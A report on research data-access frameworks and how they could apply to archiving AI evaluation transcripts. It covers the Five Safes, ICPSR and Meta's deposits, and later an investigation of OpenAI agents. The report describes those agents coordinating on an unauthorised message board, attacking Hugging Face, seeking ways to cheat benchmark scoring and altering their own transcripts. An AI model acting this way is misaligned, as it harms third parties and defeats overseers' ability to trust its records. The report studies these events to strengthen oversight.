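They also objected that the framework assesses risk at only one point in time. A trustworthy researcher may later have a reason to cheat, and a harmless table can become revealing when someone publishes another dataset that can be linked to it.

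Culnane and colleagues' most important objection is to the idea that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Supporters compare the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser, while Culnane and colleagues compare them to a house of cards. A dishonest applicant can describe a respectable project, then record the screen of a remote enclave and extract the data automatically. If the judgement about the person is wrong, the controls on projects, settings and outputs may fail too.

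Green and Ritchie call part of this critique a straw man. They say Culnane and colleagues treat "safe" as an absolute standard and then show that no such standard exists, whereas the framework treats each control as a scale. This objection is only partly fair, because Culnane and colleagues also described safety as a scale in their 2020 paper, and complained that the framework did not define any points along it.

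Green and Ritchie's better argument is that numbers would give false confidence. The value of a project and the security of a room can't be measured in a common unit. The controls also affect one another, since good software matters less if users don't understand it, and people change their behaviour in response to the rules. Moving data from a download to an enclave changes the kind of risk as well as its size. Even the most developed calculations, which estimate how easily someone could identify a person in a file, rely on guesses about the attacker's motives, time and access to other data. Green and Ritchie see the lack of a numerical measure as a strength because it means decision-makers have to collect evidence and reach agreement.

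They are right that a single risk score would mean little. But an archive could answer much of the critique by stating which attacks its controls are meant to stop, which ones they can't stop, and when it will review the question.

The two sides agree that the controls depend on one another but disagree about the consequences. SecureLab's ban on copying prevents many accidents, but it can't stop a determined user from photographing the screen. A photograph of data from a survey of thousands of people might expose a few of them, whereas one page of some evaluation transcripts could contain everything an attacker wants. The house of cards describes that second case better.

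Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, defend the framework by suggesting that it be treated as a set of norms for appropriate data sharing instead of a measure of risk. This view explains why archives accept more risk for a very valuable project, even though the project's value doesn't make a leak less likely, but it doesn't help a data owner who wants to know how likely a leak is.

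Bailie and Gong also point out that the Five Safes is a self-assessment, which assumes that the organisation sharing the data can be trusted. National statistics offices are bound by laws and public duties. An AI developer that acted as its own archive could satisfy all five conditions and still leave out the most important transcripts.

The UK's statistics regulator has a more practical complaint, that approving only narrow projects can obstruct useful research. In *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, Humpherson, the regulator's head, suggests approving broader "safe programmes", because researchers can't always name the variables they need in advance. Ritchie told Humpherson that the present system encourages people to ask for as much data as possible to avoid the delay of a second application. Broader approval would suit transcripts especially well, since a researcher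 looking for unexpected behaviour can't say beforehand where it will appear.

### What is known about breaches

If nobody can calculate the risk in advance, the next best evidence would be a record of past breaches, but little of that is public. The Service's compliance policy says that most breaches of the rules for controlled data are procedural, but gives no number. In a security message to its users, ONS reported that a small number of researchers had connected to its secure service over home Wi-Fi without going through their organisation's network, some by accident and others deliberately.

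Neither account describes stolen data, which is mildly encouraging, but activity logs wouldn't show that a user had memorised a figure or photographed the screen. The archive might learn of this only if somebody reported it. An archive of AI evaluations could give depositors and critics better evidence by publishing a yearly count of breaches, listing the type of data involved in each and how staff discovered it.

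### Five questions about a transcript

Before letting a researcher read an evaluation transcript, an archive could use the Five Safes to ask:

- Projects: does the study serve the public, whatever it may conclude about the developer?
- People: does the researcher know enough to interpret the transcript, and have good reason to keep its contents confidential?
- Settings: could the researcher copy the transcript, or paste it into an outside AI service, without the archive noticing?
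- Data: can the archive remove names, secrets or dangerous details without removing the evidence that the study needs?
- Outputs: would any quotation or figure in the results identify someone, reveal a private test item or help a reader cause harm?

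## ICPSR: graded access to restricted data, including Meta's

The UK Data Service has three access levels. ICPSR, at the University of Michigan, offers several routes for restricted data alone, and specialists at the university have proposed a scheme with seven levels. The closest precedent for a deposit by an AI developer is also at ICPSR, where Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, placed data from studies of the 2020 US election.

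### Four routes to restricted data

Researchers can use restricted data from ICPSR by secure download, in a virtual or physical enclave, or through an online analysis tool. The route generally depends on how easily someone could identify a respondent and how sensitive the answers are.

With secure download, the researcher receives an encrypted file and must keep it on an external hard drive, a computer without a network connection or an isolated network. The researcher destroys the data when the agreed period ends. ICPSR's *Restricted-use Data Deposit and Dissemination Procedures* (2022) requires a notarised affidavit confirming the destruction.

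The virtual enclave is much like the UK Data Service's SecureLab. According to ICPSR's *The VDE Application Process*, which covers its demographic data, each user names one address, including the room, and needs permission to work anywhere else. Staff must approve even a simple statistic before a user may email it to a colleague on the same project.

About 50 studies are available only in the physical enclave, a room in Ann Arbor. ICPSR uses it for highly sensitive data about people such as prison inmates and victims of violence. Researchers may not bring in laptops, the computer has no internet connection, and a staff member stays in the room the whole time. Visitors hand over all their notes for review before they leave.

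With online analysis, approved researchers run their calculations through a web interface that has limits on disclosure built into it.

To download restricted data or use it in an enclave, applicants describe their project, show that an ethics board has approved or exempted it, and submit a data use agreement signed by their institution. The lead researcher usually needs a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine, and a post at an academic or research institution. Students need a faculty sponsor. ICPSR sometimes admits journalists and government employees, but rarely people without an institutional affiliation. A similar rule for AI evaluations would exclude even skilled independent researchers.

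Approval generally takes two to four weeks, compared with three to four months for controlled data at the UK Data Service. One likely reason is that ICPSR's staff check security arrangements and paperwork but not the research's scientific merit. This approach would help an AI developer's critics, because reviewers who don't assess the research question can't reject an application because the question is awkward. But it would not be enough for dangerous transcripts, because somebody has to judge whether the research needs them.

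### What depositors can decide

ICPSR offers delayed dissemination, in which it preserves data but does not distribute them until a date agreed with the depositor. It can also preserve data without distributing them at all, if the risk of disclosure is significant or an organisation still uses the data in its work.

Delayed release would suit a private AI benchmark. The laboratory could deposit the items and transcripts soon after a run, before anyone knew which results would be embarrassing, and the archive could open them when the laboratory retired the test. Preservation without a release date is riskier, because a laboratory that ran the same test on every new model could describe it as "in use" for years. The archive should therefore set a date for reviewing the restriction.

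Depositors of restricted data can accept ICPSR's standard terms or negotiate a formal agreement between their institution and the university. The formal agreement can give them more control over who receives the data, and it determines what is in the contract that later users must sign. ICPSR then has to monitor and enforce that contract.

Some studies fit none of the standard access routes. Akmon and Jekielek (2019), in *Restricting data's use*, describe three such studies in ICPSR's childcare archive, all about Head Start, a US programme for young children and their families.

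Almost nobody could have identified a family or a childcare centre from one survey's data, but the sponsor still wanted to know who was using it. Ordinary download involved no screening, while secure download required an ethics review, a legal agreement and special computer arrangements. So ICPSR's staff kept using an old paper form that asked only for the necessary details, then emailed approved researchers a link.

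In another study, one file described the neighbourhood around each centre so precisely that someone might have identified the centre from public statistics. The depositors allowed that file only in the virtual enclave but accepted secure download for the rest. ICPSR's system could not easily assign different access routes to restricted files in the same study, so staff created two versions of the study, each with its own application.

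The remaining example covered Head Start programmes for American Indian and Alaska Native children. The sponsor had promised the tribal communities a say in later use of the data, so a committee of researchers and community representatives reviews each research plan. Applicants send the committee's approval to ICPSR with their other documents.

AI evaluations would need both of the last two arrangements. An evaluation might produce a harmless table of scores, private test items and a few dangerous transcripts. A single access rule would be too strict for the scores or too lax for the transcripts. The committee is a model for the independent panel that an AI archive would need. It assesses whether the data can answer the proposed questions and whether the team has the right experience. ICPSR's staff do not try to assess either.

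### Seven tiers and ten controls

Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023), in *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, propose seven tiers of access based on ten controls. Each tier generally keeps the controls of the tier below and adds to them:

| Control | 0 Unrestricted | 1 Registered | 2 Approved | 3 Local | 4 Remote | 5 Vault | 6 Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
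| Approval before access | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who agrees to the terms | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, perhaps an official | Researcher and institution | Researcher and institution | Researcher and institution | Researcher and institution |
| Time limit | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved location | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
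| Internet blocked | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output review | No | No | No | By the researcher | Also by trained staff | Also by trained staff | Also by trained staff |
| Proctor (a person who watches the researcher) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raw data hidden from the researcher | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Two entries are less certain than they look. For tier 2, Marcotte and colleagues require an official's agreement in one passage but only the researcher's in others. They also apply the proctor rule to tier 6, where it has little purpose because researchers submit requests from elsewhere and never see the data.

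Registration takes researchers a few minutes and gives the archive a list of users, though people can enter false details. At tier 2, someone reads the application before releasing the data, so researchers have to wait. They must also encrypt the file and work in a private place.

Tier 3 makes the researcher's institution responsible too. The institution signs the agreement and promises to use its misconduct procedures if someone breaks the rules. The researcher may have to buy a computer just for this project and keep it off the network. This makes teamwork difficult, and the archive still can't see what happens to its data.

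At tier 4, the data stay in an enclave. Teams can work together again, but they have to wait for staff to release results, and the software or computing power may be inadequate for some projects. Researchers could still copy information from the screen by hand. Marcotte and colleagues expect enclaves to replace tier 3 eventually.

The proctor at tier 5 is there to prevent such copying. Researchers have to travel to a locked room by appointment, and the archive has to pay someone to sit with them. Marcotte and colleagues give video recordings as their example of data for this tier, because recordings nearly always identify people.

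At tier 6, researchers request a calculation, and the archive returns only approved results. They don't have to travel, but the analysis is slow because they can't look at the data. An archive can make this easier by supplying artificial data to test their programs on.

In 2020, Horton, Perry and Bishop proposed three categories (open, accountable and controlled), which closely resemble the UK Data Service's levels. Marcotte and colleagues consider three too few because datasets now vary more widely in how easily someone could identify a respondent and how much harm that would do. With only a few levels, an archive has to put some data under controls that are too weak or too strict. The strictest tier would satisfy every security requirement, but it would obstruct legitimate research on most data.

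Their argument is persuasive for data that fall between two levels, such as the Head Start survey that needed only light screening. But they don't report how many datasets belong in each tier or how many breaches each control has prevented, so they don't show that seven is the right number. The UK Data Service already varies the conditions within its three levels, for instance through the Special Licence. Every extra tier also adds a procedure that staff must run and researchers must learn.

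The scheme would need changes for AI transcripts, because someone who studies a model's behaviour often needs to read one whole transcript. Marcotte and colleagues define research data as material for calculating summary results, and at every tier they forbid researchers to look up an individual respondent.

Batch access could still work for re-scoring. In the earlier example of the 200 faulty programs, a researcher could send the archive a new grader, have it run on all 1,000 transcripts and receive only the totals. Nobody outside the archive would read any dangerous or secret text. The totals would show whether the published 62% depended on the laboratory's grader. But the researcher would probably miss any misbehaviour that the new grader wasn't written to detect, and would need an enclave or a vault to find it.

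### What Meta deposited from the 2020 election studies

ICPSR's Social Media Archive (SOMAR) specialises in data from online platforms. According to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*, Meta gave $1.3 million to help build it.

Its best-known collection comes from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the study with Meta's researchers and chose 15 other outside academics to join them. Science and Nature published the first four papers in July 2023, and SOMAR opened the data to other researchers the same week, according to ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023).

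According to Princeton University, the datasets measure what participants saw and how they responded to posts that linked to civic news sites. The project also surveyed participants about their political attitudes. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* describes the deposit as data from published papers. Other researchers can therefore check and extend those papers, but they can't search Facebook's original records for things the project left out.

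SOMAR still vets applicants for this collection and provides the data only in its virtual enclave. The lead researcher must hold a doctorate or a comparable degree and work for a university or a non-profit organisation that does scientific or public interest research. SOMAR expects approval to take up to six weeks and the enclave account up to ten more working days. If a university wants to change the data use agreement, the lawyers may need up to three months.

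Inside the enclave, researchers can use R, Python and Stata. They can take out code, graphs, tables and summary statistics once staff have reviewed them, according to SOMAR (2026).

Applicants must also promise SOMAR to report only aggregated information and not to "investigate specific individuals or organizations". This protects people who took part in a survey. An archive of AI evaluations couldn't copy the wording, because the depositor would often be the organisation that researchers most want to investigate.

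Since March 2026, new users of the enclave have paid $1,000 to join and $371 for each month of use, so the first full year costs $5,452. SOMAR (2026) says the fees pay for computing, storage, security and staff. A funded research group can probably afford this, but a doctoral student who wants to check one table may not bother.

Neither SOMAR nor Meta appears to have published how many researchers have used the election data. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the collection has been scrutinized or has mostly sat unused. An AI archive should report every year how many people applied, how many it approved and how many of those published something.

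### Who vets applicants for data that Meta keeps

Meta also runs the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. ICPSR initially vetted applicants for it, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products*. In December 2025, Meta (2025) gave the task to CASD, a French centre for secure data access, and moved the applications to its own website. Meta described the new review as independent.

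The change to CASD may well have helped applicants, since CASD has long experience with confidential data and Meta expects its reviews to take only two to three weeks. But Meta could choose a new reviewer because it still controls the Content Library. SOMAR still decides who may use the deposited election data.

Approved researchers who want to search the Content Library with their own programs can work in SOMAR's enclave or in one run by Meta. According to SOMAR's *FAQ*, Meta's environment is free. Some researchers will presumably study Meta on Meta's own computers for that reason alone. If AI developers want outsiders to use an independent enclave, the developers or a public funder should pay the fees, and the developers should not choose the users.

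### The dataset without half of Facebook's US users

Meta had supplied a dataset to outside researchers before, through a consortium called Social Science One. It gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each web address shared publicly on Facebook at least 100 times since January 2017. In September 2021, Meta admitted that the data covered only about half of its US users. The company had left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect.

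By then, researchers had been using the data for about two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). The Washington Post reported that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chairman of Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" and said it showed the need for regulation.

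Facebook apologised. Its spokesperson blamed a technical issue and said the company had "proactively" told the partners affected (Towey, *Facebook admits it messed up again*). It told them only after an outsider noticed the problem. Feinberg reported in the *Independent* that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content, and they didn't match.

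The error affected some studies more than others. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to their earlier research note. Their estimate of the share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%. The error had therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against a deliberate attempt to flatter the company.

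Their main finding still held, which was that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news because it excluded web addresses with fewer than 100 public shares. The true share was 2.5% according to a separate, representative sample, so the estimated exaggeration fell from a factor of four to about three.

Both exclusions distorted the results, but researchers knew about the 100-share limit from the start and could estimate its effect. They couldn't do that for the missing users because they didn't know anyone was missing. In an AI archive, a developer that removed 40 transcripts and explained why would cause far less trouble than one that removed them by accident and told nobody.

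### Wagner's "independence by permission"

The 2020 election project had stronger safeguards. The outside academics took no pay from Meta, and another academic, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, observed the work and reported on it publicly.

Wagner thought the research was good but did not want other projects to copy the arrangement. In a commentary in Science, quoted by Times Higher Education, he wrote that "independence by permission is not independent at all". He objected that Meta had offered an extraordinary opportunity to a few chosen researchers at the cost of true independence. The outside academics had declined to become temporary Meta employees, so they never had access to the raw data. Wagner recommended longer preparation, and better protection for company staff who reveal how their platforms work.

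Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) responds to the general worry about independence by stating that the outside researchers had full "operational and intellectual independence" and did not answer to the company. Tucker, who helped start the project, presented the findings as proof that it is valuable for platforms to give outsiders data.

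Both descriptions can be true, because the academics could be free to analyse the data and publish what they found while Meta still decided whether the project happened and which data left its systems. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) compares this with research on drugs, tobacco and food, where company funding can also bias results but academics can often collect their own data, which social media researchers can rarely do.

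AI evaluation falls in between. Outsiders can run their own tests on a publicly available model, although they may not know all its settings. They can't test an unreleased model or recreate what a developer's agents did inside the developer's systems.

### Did temporary changes to the feed affect one study?

One of the project's first papers, by Guess and colleagues, compared two versions of Facebook's news feed between 24 September and 23 December 2020. Some users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual feed, ordered by Facebook's algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% smaller in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed.

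During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different algorithm might have given different results, but didn't report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect. They used the dataset from Social Science One, not the data deposited at ICPSR, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

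By a rough calculation, the normal algorithm's advantage over the newest-first feed could have been 22% rather than 41%. If the share in the newest-first feed is 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1. If the emergency changes had already reduced that figure by 24%, the share under the normal algorithm would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78.

The real correction was probably smaller. Bagchi and colleagues date the effect from 3 November, so it covered only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Guess and colleagues also counted every post from a source with at least two reports against it as untrustworthy, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor accuracy ratings. Because Bagchi and colleagues compared periods before and after the election, other changes in the news could have affected their estimate.

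The original researchers replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their overall conclusions still held. They agreed that readers should not apply the result to other periods. Their defence of the experiment is fair, since both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, but it doesn't help someone who read the paper as evidence about Facebook's normal algorithm.

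Meta told Science's editor that it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the project's researchers hadn't discussed them much. He added that leaving such things out didn't help the company when so many people suspected it of hiding something. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the changes were made or what effect they had.

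A researcher could reproduce the 40.9% figure from the deposited data without learning how the algorithm had changed. The deposit would have needed a dated list of changes to the feed, along with the measurements. AI evaluations need the same kind of list because a developer may update the model, its safety filters or the harness during a series of tests.

### Fair vetting of an incomplete deposit

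ICPSR did not cause either problem, because it didn't distribute the dataset with the missing users and its vetting had no bearing on the emergency changes. But better vetting would not have exposed the problems either, because an archive that admits every qualified critic on equal terms can still hold only what the company deposits, and the company may leave data out deliberately or by mistake.

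An AI archive could reduce this problem by requiring every deposit to include a list of all runs, the reason for each exclusion and a dated record of changes to the model and harness. A developer could still falsify the list, so the archive would need something outside the developer's control to check it against. Giglietto had Facebook's public figures, and Bagchi and colleagues had a second dataset. For a model on public sale, an outside group could rerun a sample of the test items and check whether the answers were similar. For an unreleased model, the archive would need an investigator with access to the developer's logs.

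## Outside investigators and OpenAI's transcripts in 2026

Three outside investigators came close to such access in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let them study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for records and question staff. Redwood Research and METR each published an edition of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

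OpenAI had been testing its agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed and were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how to cheat the scoring.

### Seven questions and eighteen days

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The benchmark did contribute. Its authors estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for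 a way to cheat.

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore describe one episode in detail, but could not establish whether it was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

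### Six days on site

The original plan was a single two-day visit. It grew to three visits because the investigators kept finding that they had too few records:

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They could draw no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | The set held only a minority of the agents' activity |
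| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The set held the vast majority |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader collection, but OpenAI said it would take substantial extra time to assemble. The investigators agreed to continue with the existing files as long as they could describe the gap, which they did in their next draft. OpenAI then repeated their analysis on a larger scale, found that the first set held roughly 30% of the activity, and invited them back to study a fuller set. It had selected the new transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, a simple rule that outsiders can understand and criticise.

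The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent that had coordinated many of the others, and that models had altered some of the records. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have quoted them all accurately and still missed both facts.

### Tracing 100 messages

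The investigators tested whether the final set of transcripts was complete by checking it against a copy of the message board that OpenAI had given them. Every message on the board should correspond to an action in some agent's transcript. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out shared files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one.

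Redwood Research reports that the search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only an agent that had probably written the message. In most of these six cases, the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the test environment restarted. The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so one message may appear in it twice. The search could not link the remaining message to any agent.

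Since 99 of the 100 messages came from agents in the set, few of the agents that wrote on the board can be missing from it. The lower count of 93 suggests that the transcripts lack some of what those agents did. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. These estimates are uncertain because the sample had only 100 messages. By the usual calculation, a count of 99 is compatible with a true share between about 95% and almost 100%, and a count of 93 with a share between about 86% and 97%.

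The test also cannot detect whether the transcripts omit an agent that read the board and joined the attack without posting. It does not cover messages that agents sent elsewhere, although the investigators' scans suggested that these were a small minority.

OpenAI also supplied both records. If it had accidentally lost some transcripts, the messages would probably have revealed the gap. The test would work less well against a company that removed an agent's transcript and messages together. OpenAI showed no sign of doing this, since it confirmed the embarrassing 30% figure and then provided more transcripts.

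An archive could run the same test on a deposit if the developer supplied a second record, such as network logs. The archive would need to check only a random sample, so a larger deposit would not take much more work.

### Missing times and a model that outsiders couldn't question

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the actions in between had no timestamps. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. Without them, the investigators could not easily tell which agent had discovered something first and which had copied it.

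The investigators estimated when transcript entries were written from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, they would place entry 220 at 10:10. To check the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so this check reveals little about the long stretches without any, where errors are likely to be larger.

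OpenAI supplied the correct times for a sample of 20 actions, so it evidently still had this information. A harness that saved the time with every action would have spared the investigators the exercise.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly persistent internal model". The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Anthropic's staff had tested their explanations by letting models continue from points in the saved transcripts, but the investigators at OpenAI could only read what the model had already written. If they suspected that an agent would have stopped after a clearer warning, for example, they could not test this.

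### AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. If they averaged only two million, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote summaries, producing well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked examples by hand but often had to rely on the agents' reports without verifying them. They also lacked the time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

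The investigators report that the agents made errors and poor judgements that nobody noticed for some time, and they expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable. An early search for deception also missed the altered records. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, although no human could have covered the material in six days.

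GPT-5.6 Sol also had an unusual conflict of interest, because copies of it made up the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. The investigators didn't catch it lying about those copies, but they could not rule out that it had.

These weaknesses are a strong reason to keep the transcripts available. A later team could repeat the searches with a better model, or one from another company, and see which findings recur.

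### Records within the models' reach

About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the models had altered. Every alteration the investigators found was small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Survey archives seldom have to worry that the subject of a study might edit the data. The checksums that GESIS uses detect changes made after a file arrives, but by then an AI agent may have had days to alter it. An evaluator should therefore send each part of a transcript to separate storage as soon as the harness writes it, and compute the checksum there. The system under test must not be able to reach the copy, the checksums or the program that creates them. Such a copy might also have saved some of the activity that the transcripts lost when the environment restarted.

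A perfect copy of a transcript will still contain any false entries in the original. The evaluator should therefore preserve a second record that the model could not influence, such as a network log, as carefully as the transcript.

### A good precedent, on OpenAI's terms

The investigators had good grounds for writing that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind. OpenAI admitted them eight days after it disclosed the incident, let them interview nine researchers in some depth, and twice gave them more time and data in response to gaps they had described in their drafts. The investigators accepted no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

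But OpenAI decided nearly everything else. It set the dates, agreed to the questions, assembled the files and chose when to invite the investigators back. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers learned more from this report than from METR's later, heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

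In a footnote, METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging companies from continuing to admit outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but anyone who needed the same company's permission next time would face the same pressure.

### The embedded evaluators of November 2026

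In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would examine its work from inside the company as embedded assessors.

One of the four is Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, which published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.

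OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This condition is valuable because readers will at least know which records the team wanted and didn't get.

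Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model. Under Transluce's terms, the August investigators could have reported that model's behaviour to the committee but not to the public.

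Critics objected mainly to how little the assessors could see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, called their scope very narrow in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

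OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Transluce agrees with part of the criticism. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's and calls the pilot a first step, with a broader assessment intended for early 2027.

OpenAI is right that there is no settled practice, but it had proposals to work from. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had asked developers to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged staff. It accepted redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or individual privacy. It also asked for several evaluators at each company, with protection from retaliation and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce's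 chief executive signed the letter, but Transluce then accepted weaker terms on access and publication.

The programme's purpose is also open to debate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims by developers. This would give a short visit a clear goal, but Cotra considers this kind of audit premature.

### What AEF-1 requires of an evaluator

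Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum published the standard in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. METR had already used the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report.

Under AEF-1, the developer of the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. It also states whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

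Another clause requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for reporting the vulnerabilities they discover. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the developer generally hears about a security flaw first, and the public normally hears within 60 days if the system is publicly available. The policy makes an exception for binding agreements with developers, so the terms of an embedded visit can override it.

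Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in these rules. The question about employment covers only jobs held during the evaluation. Someone could finish consulting for a developer one week, evaluate it the next and still answer "no". Scientific journals usually ask about earlier years too. PNAS asks about the previous four. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this, but the question about employment would not have revealed it.

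Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 forbids a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors, in 2025. If it still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. Nothing public suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. A third objection is that the standard can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access, the pressure METR describes in its footnote.

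An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that many of the Forum's twelve members share funders and former colleagues with the AI industry. Shared funding doesn't prove that a finding is wrong, and few people outside this circle have the necessary skills. The easiest way to settle doubts about a finding would be to let an unconnected team examine the same records, but none of the clauses that Transluce and Bak-Coleman cite would make that possible.

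### Negotiated visits and standing access

An archive with standing access would have the records before anyone asked to see them, and would admit readers under published rules. It would differ from the two arrangements at OpenAI on five points:

| | METR and Redwood Research | Transluce | Standing archive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the records | OpenAI, which added more after requests | OpenAI, though Transluce will report refusals | The depositor, under the archive's rules |
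| Who vets the readers | OpenAI agreed to admit them | OpenAI approves each person | The archive, sometimes with the data owner's approval |
| How long access lasts | Six days in three visits | Six weeks | As long as the approved project, with later projects possible |
| Who controls publication | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact non-public information | Transluce, subject to redactions and the ban on internal models | The researcher, after output review and sometimes the owner's check of the draft |
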